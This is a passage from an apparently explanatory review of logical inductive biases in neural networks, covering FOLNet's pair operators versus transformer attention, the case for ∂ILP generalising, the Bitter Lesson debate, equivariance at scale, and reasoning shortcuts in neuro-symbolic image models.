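In this derivation, the sum over tokens in join is a conjunction. *Join-Chain Network* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2022), which shares an author, Jianshu Chen, with the FOLNet paper, interprets the same sum as a disjunction. There, join computes "there exists a y such that W(x,y) and P(y)", with multiplication for AND and addition for OR, and attention is one way to implement it. FOLNet's citizenship example fits the disjunctive reading much better, since being born in the United States requires only one suitable country.

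The same formula can be an AND in one paper and an OR in the other, so its form alone doesn't determine its logical meaning. Domingos's tensor equations can express attention, but they also cover convolutional networks, kernel machines and Bayesian networks, since all of these multiply and sum. Exact deduction also depends on where the nonlinear function is applied. A Datalog rule applies its step function after the sum, whereas attention applies a softmax before the sum and nothing after it.

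### Where attention departs from forward chaining

The softmax matters most. Suppose the rule near(X) ← edge(X,Y), marked(Y) is applied to the chain a→b→c→d, where only d is marked, and attention gives equal scores to all of a token's edges and far lower scores to everything else.

| X | Attention weights | Output | Answer by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 on b | 0 | false |
| b | 1 on c | 0 | false |
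| c | 1 on d | 1 | true |
| d | ¼ on each of a, b, c, d | 0.25 | false |

Object *d* has no outgoing edge, so all its scores are equally low. Its weights must still sum to one, so they spread evenly over the four objects and give an output of 0.25. If *a* had edges to all four objects, its output would be the same, although the rule applies to *a* and not to *d*. Attention computes the share of related tokens that have a property, whereas the rule requires only that at least one does. A network can work around this, for example by sending the spare weight to a special token at the start of the text, but it has to learn to do so.

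Attention suits relations in which each object has one partner, such as "the mother of x" or "the word before x". Mijangos and colleagues show that attention treats relations as random, with αᵢⱼ as the probability of token j given token i. If exactly one token is related to x, and α(x,y) is the probability that it is y, then Σ_y α(x,y)P(y) is exactly the probability that this token has property P, provided that the choice of token and the property are independent.

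Attention also differs from deduction in that the values it combines can be any real numbers, including negative ones. A transformer adds each layer's output to the token's previous vector, and Zhang and colleagues compare this skip connection to keeping known facts for later steps. But adding a negative number can cancel an earlier fact, whereas the immediate consequence operator never removes one. The argument that forward chaining must reach a fixed point therefore does not apply to transformers.

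Forward chaining applies one fixed set of rules R in every round, as does Chen's formal description, but in the actual network the kernels that stand for rules depend on the text. Chen defends this by pointing out that "A if B" is itself a statement, "A or not B", so the network can derive rules as it derives facts. The learned matrices that produce the kernels also differ between layers, so FOLNet, like the Neural Logic Machine, has to learn a rule again for every layer that uses it.

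Within a layer, attention uses the same weights for every token, so it is lifted in the sense that its computation does not depend on which objects are involved. It can also perform one kind of deduction step, which derives a property of a token x from a property of some token related to x. Zhang and colleagues prove that chains of such steps can express rules whose variables form a tree, with one layer per level of the tree and one head per leaf. They assume that every relation can be computed from the properties of individual tokens. The rule for full siblings is outside this class because its variables form a ring. These results show that a transformer with suitable weights would perform deduction, but not that a trained transformer does.

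### Composing two relations

The recursive path rule derives a relation between x and y from two relations that share a third object, as trans does but join does not. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) study this operation directly in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*. Their network receives two relations A and B as tables of zeros and ones, with one token for each pair (i,j), and must output for every pair whether some k satisfies both A(i,k) and B(k,j).

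They prove that a small transformer with one layer of standard attention cannot do this for large inputs, even with unlimited precision. "Small" means that the number of heads, the length of the vectors and the size of the output network all grow more slowly than any fixed power of the number of tokens. For a single pair (i,j), the network has to find a position where row i of A and column j of B both contain a 1, but these entries are on different tokens. An attention head adds up contributions from the row and the column separately, so it never compares the two entries at the same position. The small output network then has to recover the answer from a few totals.

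A single layer of triangular attention with one head can solve the task. This mechanism, used in the Edge Transformer described later, combines the pairs (i,k) and (k,j) before summing over k. The theorem does not rule out deeper standard transformers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues see no solution with any fixed number of standard layers, but have not proved that none exists.

FOLNet's trans resembles triangular attention but is simpler, because its weights depend only on the pair (x,a), not on (a,y). It still takes a lot of computation. With T tokens, one channel of trans takes T³ multiplications, which is about 2 million for 128 tokens and 134 million for 512. The weighted sum in one 64-feature attention head takes 64T², which is about 1 million for 128 tokens and 17 million for 512.

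### The comparison with BERT

Chen tested whether these additions improve a language model by comparing FOLNet with BERT, a 2018 transformer. BERT first learns by predicting hidden words, then learns a specific task from labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Chen retrained BERT with the same settings as FOLNet, on the same 16 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia and books, and tested both models on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English tasks. These include judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE is one such task), whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a film review is positive. The table shows medians of five runs.

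| Model | Numbers per pair | Parameters | RTE | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, retrained | none | 110M | 66.8 | 82.7 |
| FOLNet with join and assoc, BERT's position encoding | 12 | 110M | 72.2 | 84.0 |
| The same with FOLNet's position encoding | 12 | 109M | 72.9 | 84.7 |
| The same with larger pair vectors | 64 | 110M | 74.7 | 85.1 |
| + trans | 64 | 110M | 80.9 | 86.2 |
| + prod | 64 | 117M | 81.6 | 86.7 |
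| + mu | 64 | 124M | 83.2 | 87.3 |
| + cjoin (full model) | 64 | 138M | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| Full model with smaller pair vectors | 12 | 137M | 75.8 | 85.6 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison. Both models have the operators of self-attention, the same position encoding and about the same number of parameters. The main difference is the pair branch, which raises the average by 1.3 points. The margin over BERT's published average of 83.1 is smaller, at 0.9 points, because the retrained BERT did worse than the original on some tasks, most noticeably QNLI, where it scored 88.2 instead of 91.7. Better position encoding raises FOLNet's average by another 0.7 points to 84.7, but an existing encoding from the T5 transformer gives it the same average.

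Adding trans raises the average by 1.1 points, the largest gain from any single operator in this sequence. About two thirds of that comes from RTE, which rises from 74.7 to 80.9. MNLI, a task of the same kind, improves by only one point, and the scores for sentiment and paraphrases fall slightly. RTE has 2,500 training examples, compared with 393,000 for MNLI, so trans may help mainly when labelled data are scarce. Because Chen added the operators in one fixed order, the table does not show how much each would contribute without the others.

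The size of the pair vectors matters more when more operators use them. Increasing the vectors from 12 to 64 numbers per pair adds 0.4 points with only the join and assoc operators, but 2.1 points with all the operators. This supports Chen's explanation that the network needs room to store the relations it derives.

### Size, cost and what the gain shows

The full model has 138 million parameters, a quarter more than BERT, so some of its 5-point lead could come from size. Size does not explain the gain from trans, since the models with and without it both have about 110 million parameters. Nor does it explain FOLNet's lead over DeBERTa, another transformer in the BERT family, which has 134 million parameters. On MNLI, FOLNet scored 88.2 and DeBERTa 86.3 after training on the smaller text collection.

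This lead shrinks with scale. With 160 gigabytes of training text, the base models scored 89.4 and 88.8 on MNLI, and the large models scored 91.2 and 91.1. On the GLUE average, FOLNet's lead over RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, falls from 4.4 points to 2.8 and then to 1.7. This doesn't necessarily mean that the logical operators stop helping, because scores near the ceiling leave less room for improvement. A large FOLNet with 437 million parameters came close to Megatron, a transformer with 3.9 billion, which scored 91.4 on MNLI.

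Computation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Chen trained every FOLNet on sequences of only 128 tokens, short enough for trans to be practical, and the smallest training run still used 512 graphics processors for 12 hours. Chen gives no running time for the retrained BERT and includes no transformer with extra layers to match FOLNet's computation. The pair branch alone stores 64 × 128² numbers per layer, more than ten times as many as the token branch. At 100,000 tokens, an ordinary length for a current language model, it would store 640 billion per layer. Chen describes a version that generates text, as current language models do, but tested only the version that reads a complete passage.

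Even with equal compute, a gain would not show that logic was responsible. The ablation supports storing information about pairs and combining two pairs through a third token, but there are reasons other than logic to do both. Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Simplex* that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, uses attention similar to the Edge Transformer's because of the geometry of proteins. A test of the logical interpretation would compare trans with an operation on pairs that uses as much compute but cannot be read as a rule.

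GLUE is also the wrong test for the generalisation that motivates built-in logic. It measures how well a pretrained model adapts to new tasks, usually with thousands of labelled examples, and its test sentences are much like the training ones. Chen also tested the large model on GLUE without fine-tuning, and it beat RoBERTa on seven of eight tasks, by 7.2 points on average. But it scored only 58.2 on RTE, where always giving the most common answer scores 52.7. None of these tasks systematically increases the number of objects or deduction steps.

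### Two tests of reasoning

FOLIO is a set of logic puzzles in English. Each puzzle has several premises and a conclusion, and the model must answer "true", "false" or "unknown". In one puzzle, the premises list six types of wild turkey and rule out five of them for a turkey called Tom, so Tom must be the remaining type. The models were fine-tuned on 1,004 puzzles and tested on 204.

| Pretraining text | FOLNet | Transformer | Difference in puzzles |
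|---|---|---|---|
| 16GB, base models | 64.2 | BERT: 57.8 | +13 |
| 160GB, base models | 64.2 | RoBERTa: 64.7 | −1 |
| 160GB, large models | 70.6 | RoBERTa: 67.7 | +6 |

With 204 puzzles, the standard error of each score is a little over three percentage points, so the two comparisons with RoBERTa are consistent with no difference. Chen reports a lead of 3.9 points for the large model in the text, but the scores in the table differ by 2.9. The transformer results came from FOLIO's creators, so training was not matched as it was in the GLUE comparison. Chen notes that FOLNet handled inputs of up to 512 tokens after pretraining on 128, but fine-tuning on FOLIO had already used the longer inputs.

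An experiment in the paper's appendix is more relevant to depth generalisation. It uses CLUTRR, a set of short stories about families in which the model must work out how two people are related by combining several stated relationships. Chen fine-tuned the base model on stories that need either two to three or two to four relationships, and tested it on stories that need up to ten. FOLNet beat BERT by 8 to 41 percentage points outside the training range and by 54 to 81 points within it.

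The second range casts doubt on the baseline, because a lead of 81 points means that BERT scored at most 19% on a story length it had trained on. It had hardly learned the task. Chen took BERT's results from the 2019 paper that introduced CLUTRR and did not retrain it. A graph attention network is a better comparison. It received the family relationships as a graph and did not need to read the stories. FOLNet roughly matched it on the training lengths and beat it by 10 to 20 points on stories with ten relationships. This is the best evidence that FOLNet generalises to longer deductions, though ten steps still fit within its twelve layers.

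### What became of FOLNet

By late 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of these results or a larger language model built on FOLNet. The public code dates from September 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The release includes trained models and scripts for GLUE and for SQuAD, a question-answering test, but lists none for FOLIO or CLUTRR.

Attention over three tokens at once predates FOLNet and has been more widely adopted. Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* as an inductive bias for logical reasoning and found it useful for reinforcement learning agents. For each token i, their mechanism scores every pair of tokens j and k using the three-way product Σ_l Q_il K_jl K′_kl, where Q holds the queries, K and K′ hold two sets of keys, and l runs over the entries of each vector. A softmax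 over all pairs turns the scores into weights. This resembles a rule such as new(X) ← r(X,Y,Z), p(Y), q(Z). Unlike trans, the mechanism produces a property of one token and does not keep a vector for every pair.

Roy and colleagues, most of them at Meta, adapted this mechanism to language models. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the text's length, so they let each token consider only pairs with one member from a window of 512 tokens and the other from a window of 32. This takes as much computation as ordinary attention over about 48,000 tokens. For the same amount of training text, their models outperformed standard transformers of similar size on mathematics, programming and reasoning, and their loss fell faster as the number of parameters grew. Because the windows are narrow, the models cannot always combine two distant facts in one step.

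Kozachinskiy and colleagues reduce the computation in another way. Their Strassen attention builds the score for three tokens from three ordinary dot products. This allows fast matrix multiplication, so the running time grows roughly as the sequence length to the power 2.37. One layer can compose two relations, and in their experiments it learned to do so. *Poly-attention* (2026) presents a general scheme for attention of this kind, motivated by tasks such as repeated function composition that simple self-attention networks provably cannot solve. These later designs keep the interaction between three tokens but, unlike FOLNet, are not derived from Horn clauses.

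## Why built-in logic should help generalisation, premise by premise

"Logical inductive bias" covers several assumptions, and a network can have some of them without the others. For example, it can use attention over three tokens without Horn clauses, repeated rounds or readable rules. Separating these assumptions makes it easier to see what each should contribute and where the case for built-in logic can fail.

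### Six assumptions under one name

The way forward chaining works should lead to the kinds of generalisation in this table, but experiments have isolated only some of these effects.

| Assumption | Should mainly help | Systems that have it | Systems that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rule holds for all objects | Size, composition | ∂ILP, NLM, DLM; FOLNet and transformers only in part | LatentGamma |
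| Predicates have few arguments | Size | ∂ILP and FOLNet (at most two), NLM and DLM (usually two or three), transformers (one, or two inside a layer) | Perceptrons that read the whole problem as one list |
| The network stores facts about pairs | Depth, composition | ∂ILP, NLM, DLM, FOLNet | Standard transformers |
| Every round applies the same step | Depth | ∂ILP, LatentGamma, looped transformers | NLM, FOLNet, standard transformers |
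| Facts are never retracted | Depth | ∂ILP, LatentGamma | NLM, FOLNet, transformers |
| A few near-discrete rules are enough | Size, depth | ∂ILP, DFOL, DLM with readable rules | NLM, FOLNet, transformers |

Treating all objects alike is a kind of symmetry. If f is the network and g renames the objects in a problem x, then f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), so renaming the objects before the deduction gives the same result as renaming them after. Functions with this property are called equivariant, and NLMs are equivariant under every renaming.

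Self-attention has a related property, which Mijangos and colleagues include in their classification. Without position encodings, shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Renaming is different because it replaces one token with another. A transformer trained on text about *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* has learned a vector for each name, but its vector for *e* is untrained. The mask in text generators also weakens the shuffling symmetry, since masked attention is equivariant only when all tokens shift by the same amount.

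A limit on arity helps a network generalise across problem sizes because a fact about two objects has the same form whether the problem has 4 objects or 400. A perceptron that reads the whole problem as one list needs new inputs and new weights for every object added. The triangle example showed a drawback of this limit.

Never retracting a fact should help with depth because it makes extra rounds harmless, at least in exact logic. A system trained with three rounds can run for ten without losing any correct conclusion. Near-discrete rules help because values close to 0 or 1 lose less when the network multiplies them many times. Evans and Grefenstette found that on clean data, ∂ILP put all its weight on a single definition of each predicate unless it got stuck in a local minimum.

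### The argument that ∂ILP is "doomed to generalise"

None of these assumptions contains a particular rule, such as the definition of a path, so they can't guarantee correct answers on their own. Evans and Grefenstette nevertheless claim that ∂ILP, unlike the perceptron that failed at Fizz, is "doomed to generalise" because it can only learn rules with variables. They relied on this claim when choosing settings such as the learning rate, which they compared on the training data instead of on separate validation data.

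The claim needs four premises if it is to mean that ∂ILP generalises correctly:

1. Some program in ∂ILP's rule language gives the right answers for problems of every size.
2. Training finds that program, or an equivalent one, and not a rival that fits the same examples.
3. The input facts are correct.
4. The test problems obey the same rules as the training problems.

With enough rounds of deduction, the answers on larger problems must then be right. The restriction to rules with variables guarantees only that whatever ∂ILP learns will apply to new objects, not that the resulting answers will be right. Similarly, a bias by Mitchell's definition only helps to imply what the algorithm will predict, and the prediction may be false if the bias is false.

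### When no rule in the language is right

∂ILP's rules have no negation, so adding input facts never removes a conclusion. This prevents it from learning some relations, such as cut_off(X,Y), which means that no path leads from X to Y. In the chain a→b→c→d, cut_off(d,a) is true, but adding the edge d→a makes it false. Rules that derive cut_off(d,a) from the chain's three edges will still derive it after the fourth is added, so no set of rules over edge facts gets both graphs right. ∂ILP would still return a program and apply it to graphs of any size. An NLM can negate a predicate, so it can compute the right answer if it has enough layers for the graph.

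Exceptions cause a similar problem, because ∂ILP's rules may not mention constants. Evans and Grefenstette get around this by putting special objects into the background facts. For example, their number tasks need to refer to 0, so they supply a predicate zero that is true only of 0. This works well if someone knows in advance which objects are special, but ∂ILP cannot discover exceptions.

### Two rules for the same ten numbers

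Even if the right program is in the language, the examples may not pick it out. Evans and Grefenstette's own training data for Buzz contain the numbers 0 to 9, with 0 and 5 as positive examples and the rest as negative ones. One solution ∂ILP found is the following, with the predicates renamed:

```
buzz(X)    ← zero(X)
buzz(X)    ← buzz(Y), plus5(Y,X)
plus5(X,Y) ← plus3(X,Z), plus2(Z,Y)
```

We can get a rival program by changing one predicate in the second line:

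```
buzz(X)    ← zero(X)
buzz(X)    ← zero(Y), plus5(Y,X)
plus5(X,Y) ← plus3(X,Z), plus2(Z,Y)
```

The original program accepts any number that is five more than an accepted number. The rival program accepts only 0 and 5.

| Number | Training label | Original program | Rival program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| The other numbers up to 9 | no | no | no |
| 10 | not in training | yes | no |
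| 15 | not in training | yes | no |

Both programs contain only variables and fit all ten examples. They are equally long, so a preference for short programs doesn't favour either. Both versions of the second line use an invented predicate and have the same number of extra variables, so any template that allows one allows the other.

Running ∂ILP 100 times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss would not solve this, because the rival can reach the same loss as the original, so a run that ended at the rival would also have reached a global minimum. Gradient descent may favour the rival early in training. The fact zero(0) has the value 1 from the start, whereas buzz(0) reaches 1 only once the network has learned the base rule. Until then, given a correct plus5, the rival derives buzz(5) at a higher value than the original does.

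Fizz does not have this particular problem because its training data include three multiples of three, so a rival that accepted only 0 and 3 would get 6 wrong. Adding 10 to the Buzz data would rule out the rival there too.

### How many examples rule out the rivals?

A template allows only finitely many programs, and every wrong program gets some problem wrong, so a finite training set can in principle exclude all the wrong ones. In this sense, enough data can make Evans and Grefenstette's claim true, but they give no way to calculate how much is enough. Variety also matters. They train on several sets of background facts where they can, so that ∂ILP is less likely to pick up on an accidental feature of one set. More training problems won't help if they all share that feature. For example, the rule that a person has a father if that person has a mother held in every family tree that Zimmer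 and colleagues' generator produced.

Transformers have the same problem, with a different rule language. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fixed set of transformer weights, leaving position encodings aside, defines a function on sequences of any length. If training finds weights that carry out the right procedure, the transformer will generalise too. One of the paper's transformers, trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers, counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100.

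They describe such procedures in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer and loops are not allowed. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- a single transformer can represent the right procedure for all lengths;
- the procedure has a simple RASP-L program;
- the training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

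These conditions closely match the premises that the right program can be written in the language and that training finds it. The comparison between ∂ILP and a transformer therefore depends on which language can express the true rule simply. Recursive rules, such as the definition of a path, are short in Datalog, but in a language without loops the program must include each round separately or use another method.

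In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how much data it takes to tell rival programs apart. They use C-RASP, a more formal relative of RASP-L built around counting. According to a common hypothesis, transformers generalise to longer inputs exactly when C-RASP can express the task. However, no computable formula gives a training length that is always enough to identify the right C-RASP program, even when the program's maximum size is known. For two restricted versions of the language, Zetzsche and colleagues prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the program's size, improving on the previous doubly exponential bound.

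Their main example is deciding whether a string of a's and b's with at most k a's has an even number of them. C-RASP can express this for any fixed k, yet transformers fail to generalise even for k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute this to the number of examples needed, since their bound for this task grows exponentially with k. For checking whether a string has more than k a's, the bound grows only as a power of k, and transformers generalised much better in their experiments. C-RASP can express both tasks, so a task being expressible is not enough for transformers to generalise on it.

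### Wrong facts and changed rules

Correct rules can spread an error in the input. If the edge b→c is missing from the chain a→b→c→d, the path rules miss four of the six paths. In a chain of ten edges, a missing fifth edge removes 30 of the 55 paths. Adding a false edge d→a to the four-object chain turns it into a cycle, and the rules then derive all 16 possible path atoms, ten of which are false in the original graph. A table of memorised answers would not spread errors like this. Such errors matter most when another network reads the facts from images, because that network will make some mistakes.

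Wrong labels can also lead ∂ILP to put all its weight on a wrong rule, so that concentration of weight is not evidence that the rule is right. Evans and Grefenstette note that this happens if someone swaps all the positive and negative examples of even numbers, in which case ∂ILP learns the rule for odd numbers.

The rules themselves may also change between training and test. Suppose path(X,Y) means that a passenger can travel from station X to station Y on one ticket, and no route in the training networks has more than three legs. If tickets expire after three legs, the recursive rules fit all the training data but give the wrong answer for stations four legs apart. Similarly, the rival Buzz program would be right for a game in which players say "Buzz" only at 0 and 5, and logic does not determine which version of the game the test will use.

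### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

A more general objection is that built-in structure may help at first, but plain learning may overtake it as data and computing power grow. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that this has happened repeatedly in AI. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Programs using search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning then did better with even less human knowledge.

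Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering structure. Sutton's list of things to stop building in includes "objects" and "symmetries", and treating all objects alike is a symmetry. This objection applies more clearly to ∂ILP's program templates, which the user chooses for each task, than to its rules with variables. Such rules can describe a huge range of relations, and ∂ILP learns the definition of a path instead of starting with it.

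The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that convolutional networks owe much of their success to a human design choice that lets them recognise an object anywhere in an image. Learning this from data would take several orders of magnitude more training. Brooks also argues that building in less does not remove human effort, because people then put their knowledge into the training data and the choice of network. Sutton does acknowledge in his essay that modern vision systems keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

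Large language models do not settle the argument. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* quotes a later interview in which Sutton calls it an interesting question whether they are an example of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation but also absorb a lot of human knowledge from their training text.

### What happens to built-in symmetry at scale

Sutton's prediction is easier to test on symmetries in images and physics than on logical rules. If a molecule rotates, its energy should stay the same and the forces on its atoms should rotate with it. A network can have this property built in or learn it from data.

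Some evidence favours learning structure over building it in. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that image transformers can end up more equivariant after training than convolutional networks, although their architecture does not require it. Model size, the amount of data and the training method can affect equivariance more than the architecture does. But networks of every kind were less equivariant on test images and unfamiliar data than on the training data, and the larger problems that designers of logical networks want to solve are also unfamiliar data.

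*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary transformers with equivariant ones, which have built-in symmetry, on a problem about interacting rigid bodies. The equivariant transformers made better use of limited data. Ordinary transformers could close this gap if they trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples (data augmentation). But with equal computation, the equivariant transformers did better at every budget tested.

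The gap can even widen with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks on up to 34 million molecular examples to predict energies and forces. They fitted the error to L = F·C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation and F and γ are fitted for each architecture. Networks with more built-in symmetry had a larger γ, so their relative advantage grew with computation. For example, a thousand times more computation divides the error by about 4 if γ = 0.2, but by about 8 if γ = 0.3. Training an unchanged architecture with a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not give the same benefit.

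These results count against a general rule that learning always overtakes built-in structure, but they apply only partly to logic. Randomly renaming the objects in each training problem would be the counterpart of rotating a molecule. Brehmer and colleagues' findings suggest that a transformer could learn to treat objects alike in this way, though perhaps with more computation. Rotational symmetry holds exactly for molecules, as renaming symmetry does for pure deduction problems. In ordinary text, however, a network that ignored names would lose useful information, such as the evidence that the name "Mary" gives about whether somebody can be a father. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's largest models are also small by current standards, because they had to fit on a single graphics processor.

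### Does a bias for one task hurt another?

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, test directly whether different tasks benefit from different biases. They replace a transformer's non-linear functions with splines and leave the rest of the architecture unchanged. The functions they replace are the softmax in the attention layers and the GeLU, a smooth curve that the small feed-forward network applies to each number. A spline is a curve made of short straight segments whose heights training can adjust.

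The experiment has two stages. In the first, eight transformers with different starting weights train on one task and share splines. Each transformer learns its weights from most of the training data, while the splines learn from a held-out part, which stops them from merely fitting one set of weights. In the second, Teney and colleagues fix the splines and train new transformers from scratch on the same task or a different one. They average the results over six random seeds.

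They used eight small tasks, including addition, copying a sequence, checking whether parentheses balance, and nested arithmetic modulo 7. On ordinary addition and nested arithmetic, the new architectures learned two to three times faster than a tuned standard transformer. On several tasks, the results also depended less on the random seed. Most of the benefit came from replacing the GeLU, because the attention functions were hard to improve.

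The copying task also measured generalisation to longer sequences. Teney and colleagues trained the transformers' weights on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and tested the models on sequences of 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely on lengths it had not seen. A position encoding called ALiBi helped, and optimised splines helped further, but they did not solve the task. The splines had an advantage because they were tuned on lengths of up to 15.

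These gains rarely carried over to other tasks. An architecture usually did best on the task it was tuned for, and many did worse than a standard transformer on other tasks. The clearest transfer was between ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. The comparison uses accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, between 150 and 3,000 depending on the task, so a low score may reflect slow learning rather than a lower final accuracy.

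On English text and code, the gains were much smaller but transferred better. In another test, on web text, Teney and colleagues tuned a spline on a two-layer model and reused it in larger ones. With 12 layers, the spline gave a loss of 3.68, compared with 3.72 for standard functions. With 8 layers, it matched GeLU at 3.72. The 12-layer model took nearly three times as long to train with the exact spline as with the standard ReLU function, but a polynomial approximation of the spline took about as long as ReLU and reached a loss of 3.69.

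The study shows that a bias tuned to one narrow task can hurt performance on another. It is weaker evidence against logical biases, because none of the six assumptions concerns the shape of these curves and none of the tasks involves learning Datalog rules. Tuning an architecture for one task also does nothing to keep it useful for others, whereas a rule language is meant to serve many tasks. Teney and colleagues leave open whether specialisation has to hurt performance on other tasks this much, and propose next optimising one architecture for several tasks at once.

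## When the facts must be learned from images

Most of the systems described so far received their facts as symbols, and the argument for built-in logic depends on those facts being correct. If the input is an image, a network must first identify the objects in the image and the predicates that hold of them. Designers can train this network separately, with a label for every object, or together with the logic, using only the final answers. Joint training needs far fewer labels, but the resulting system can reach right answers from wrong facts.

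### From pixels to ground atoms

Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) connected an object detector to differentiable forward chaining two years before NEUMANN. Their paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, describes a three-stage system called the Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoner (NSFR).

1. The detector turns the image into one vector per object. In their example, each vector has eight numbers: the probabilities of three colours and three shapes, and two coordinates for the object's position.
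2. A converter gives every ground atom a starting value. For color(obj3, red), it reads the probability of red from the third object's vector. For closeby(obj1, obj2), it measures the distance d between the two centres and computes σ(wd + b), where w and b come from training.
3. Forward chaining applies weighted rules for a fixed number of rounds. The answer is the final value of an atom such as kp(img), which means that the image follows the pattern.

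The third stage works much like ∂ILP and uses the product for AND. For "there exists" and for joining old and new values, NSFR uses a smooth maximum, γ log Σ exp(xᵢ/γ), and scales the results down if they exceed 1. This almost removes the double counting caused by the probabilistic sum. With γ = 0.01, joining 0.5 to 0.5 gives 0.507 instead of 0.75. Every input receives some gradient, but at this γ an input 0.1 below the largest receives only about 1/22,000 as much as the largest does.

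Shindo and colleagues tested NSFR on Kandinsky patterns, which are artificial images of coloured shapes arranged according to a rule. One rule requires two pairs of objects with matching shapes, with only one pair also matching in colour. The table gives accuracy on test images. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier, and the model in the middle column combines NSFR's detector, YOLO, with a multilayer perceptron.

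| Pattern | NSFR | YOLO + perceptron | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 100 | 98.1 | 50.8 |
| Three pairs | 100 | 91.3 | 51.7 |
| Objects close together | 100 | 91.4 | 54.5 |
| Red triangle | 95.6 | 78.4 | 57.2 |
| Objects on a line, with a pair | 100 | 66.2 | 51.9 |
| Nine circles | 95.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

Both baselines scored 100% on their training images, so they had memorised much of them. But NSFR did not have to learn the patterns, because Shindo and colleagues gave it the correct rules. They also trained the detector beforehand on 15,000 labelled figures, and the predicates for "close together" and "on a line" on 5,000 examples each. The comparison with the perceptron therefore mainly shows the value of supplying the rules in advance.

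Known rules also protect against misleading training data. In CLEVR-Hans, a set of rendered 3D scenes, the training images contain cues that correlate with the correct class but are absent from the test images. On the three-class version, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.6% in validation to 70.3% in testing, while NSFR scored about 98% on both. Someone has to supply such rules, although Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, find that language models can often write logical constraints from a description.

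In neither experiment did the final answers train the detector. Shindo and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Evans and Grefenstette had already taken a step towards joint training. In one series of experiments, they gave ∂ILP the last hidden layer of their fixed digit classifier instead of its digit probabilities, so ∂ILP had to learn which features stood for which digit while it learned the rules. On the predecessor task, it learned to map the image of a digit n to 9 − n (0 to 9, 1 to 8), which reversed the order of the digits and let it use the successor relation directly.

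Let x and y be the digits in two images, with the label "yes" if y is the predecessor of x. The network reads them as x′ = 9 − x and y′ = 9 − y, and checks whether y′ is the successor of x′:

y′ = x′ + 1

9 − y = (9 − x) + 1

y = x − 1

The last line is the definition of a predecessor, so the reversed reading gives the right label for all 100 pairs of digits, and more training images cannot rule it out. If the correct rule were fixed in advance, only the correct reading would fit, because each digit would have to be read as one more than the digit before it, and any shift would move at least one of the ten digits out of range. Letting the network choose the direction of the successor relation adds exactly one alternative, the reversal.

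The error appears when the same digit reader is used in a new task with its own fixed rules.

| New task | Images | Right answer | Answer from reversed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the digit even? | 4 | yes | no (reads 5) |
| What is the sum? | 2 and 3 | 5 | 13 (reads 7 and 6) |
| Are the digits equal? | 4 and 4 | yes | yes (reads 5 and 5) |
| Do they differ by two? | 2 and 4 | yes | yes (reads 7 and 5) |

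The even-number task gives a wrong answer for every image, because 9 − n is odd exactly when n is even. The last two tasks would never reveal the problem, so success on one new task does not prove that the digits are right.

This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines as a case where a system predicts labels accurately and consistently with its given knowledge, but assigns the wrong concepts to its inputs. The paper's example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should, even if its training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians. Marra and colleagues describe how this confusion could cause harm in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

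### Counting the readings that fit

Whether a shortcut exists depends on the rules and the labels, so one can look for it before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a puzzle whose solutions are the possible readings of the images. Suppose a network must learn to read the digits 0 to 3, and is trained only on the facts that images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that images of 1 and 2 do too. If each kind of image must get a different digit, eight readings fit, because the two pairs of digits can be swapped, and so can the digits within each pair. Labelling the image of a 1 also settles the 2, but the 0 and the 3 can still be swapped.

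Takemura and colleagues trace such shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. Even when no two digits can swap places, three or more may be able to rotate, so checking pairs is not enough. They prove that deciding whether only the intended reading fits is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program checks this with a logic solver and adds constraints until only one reading remains.

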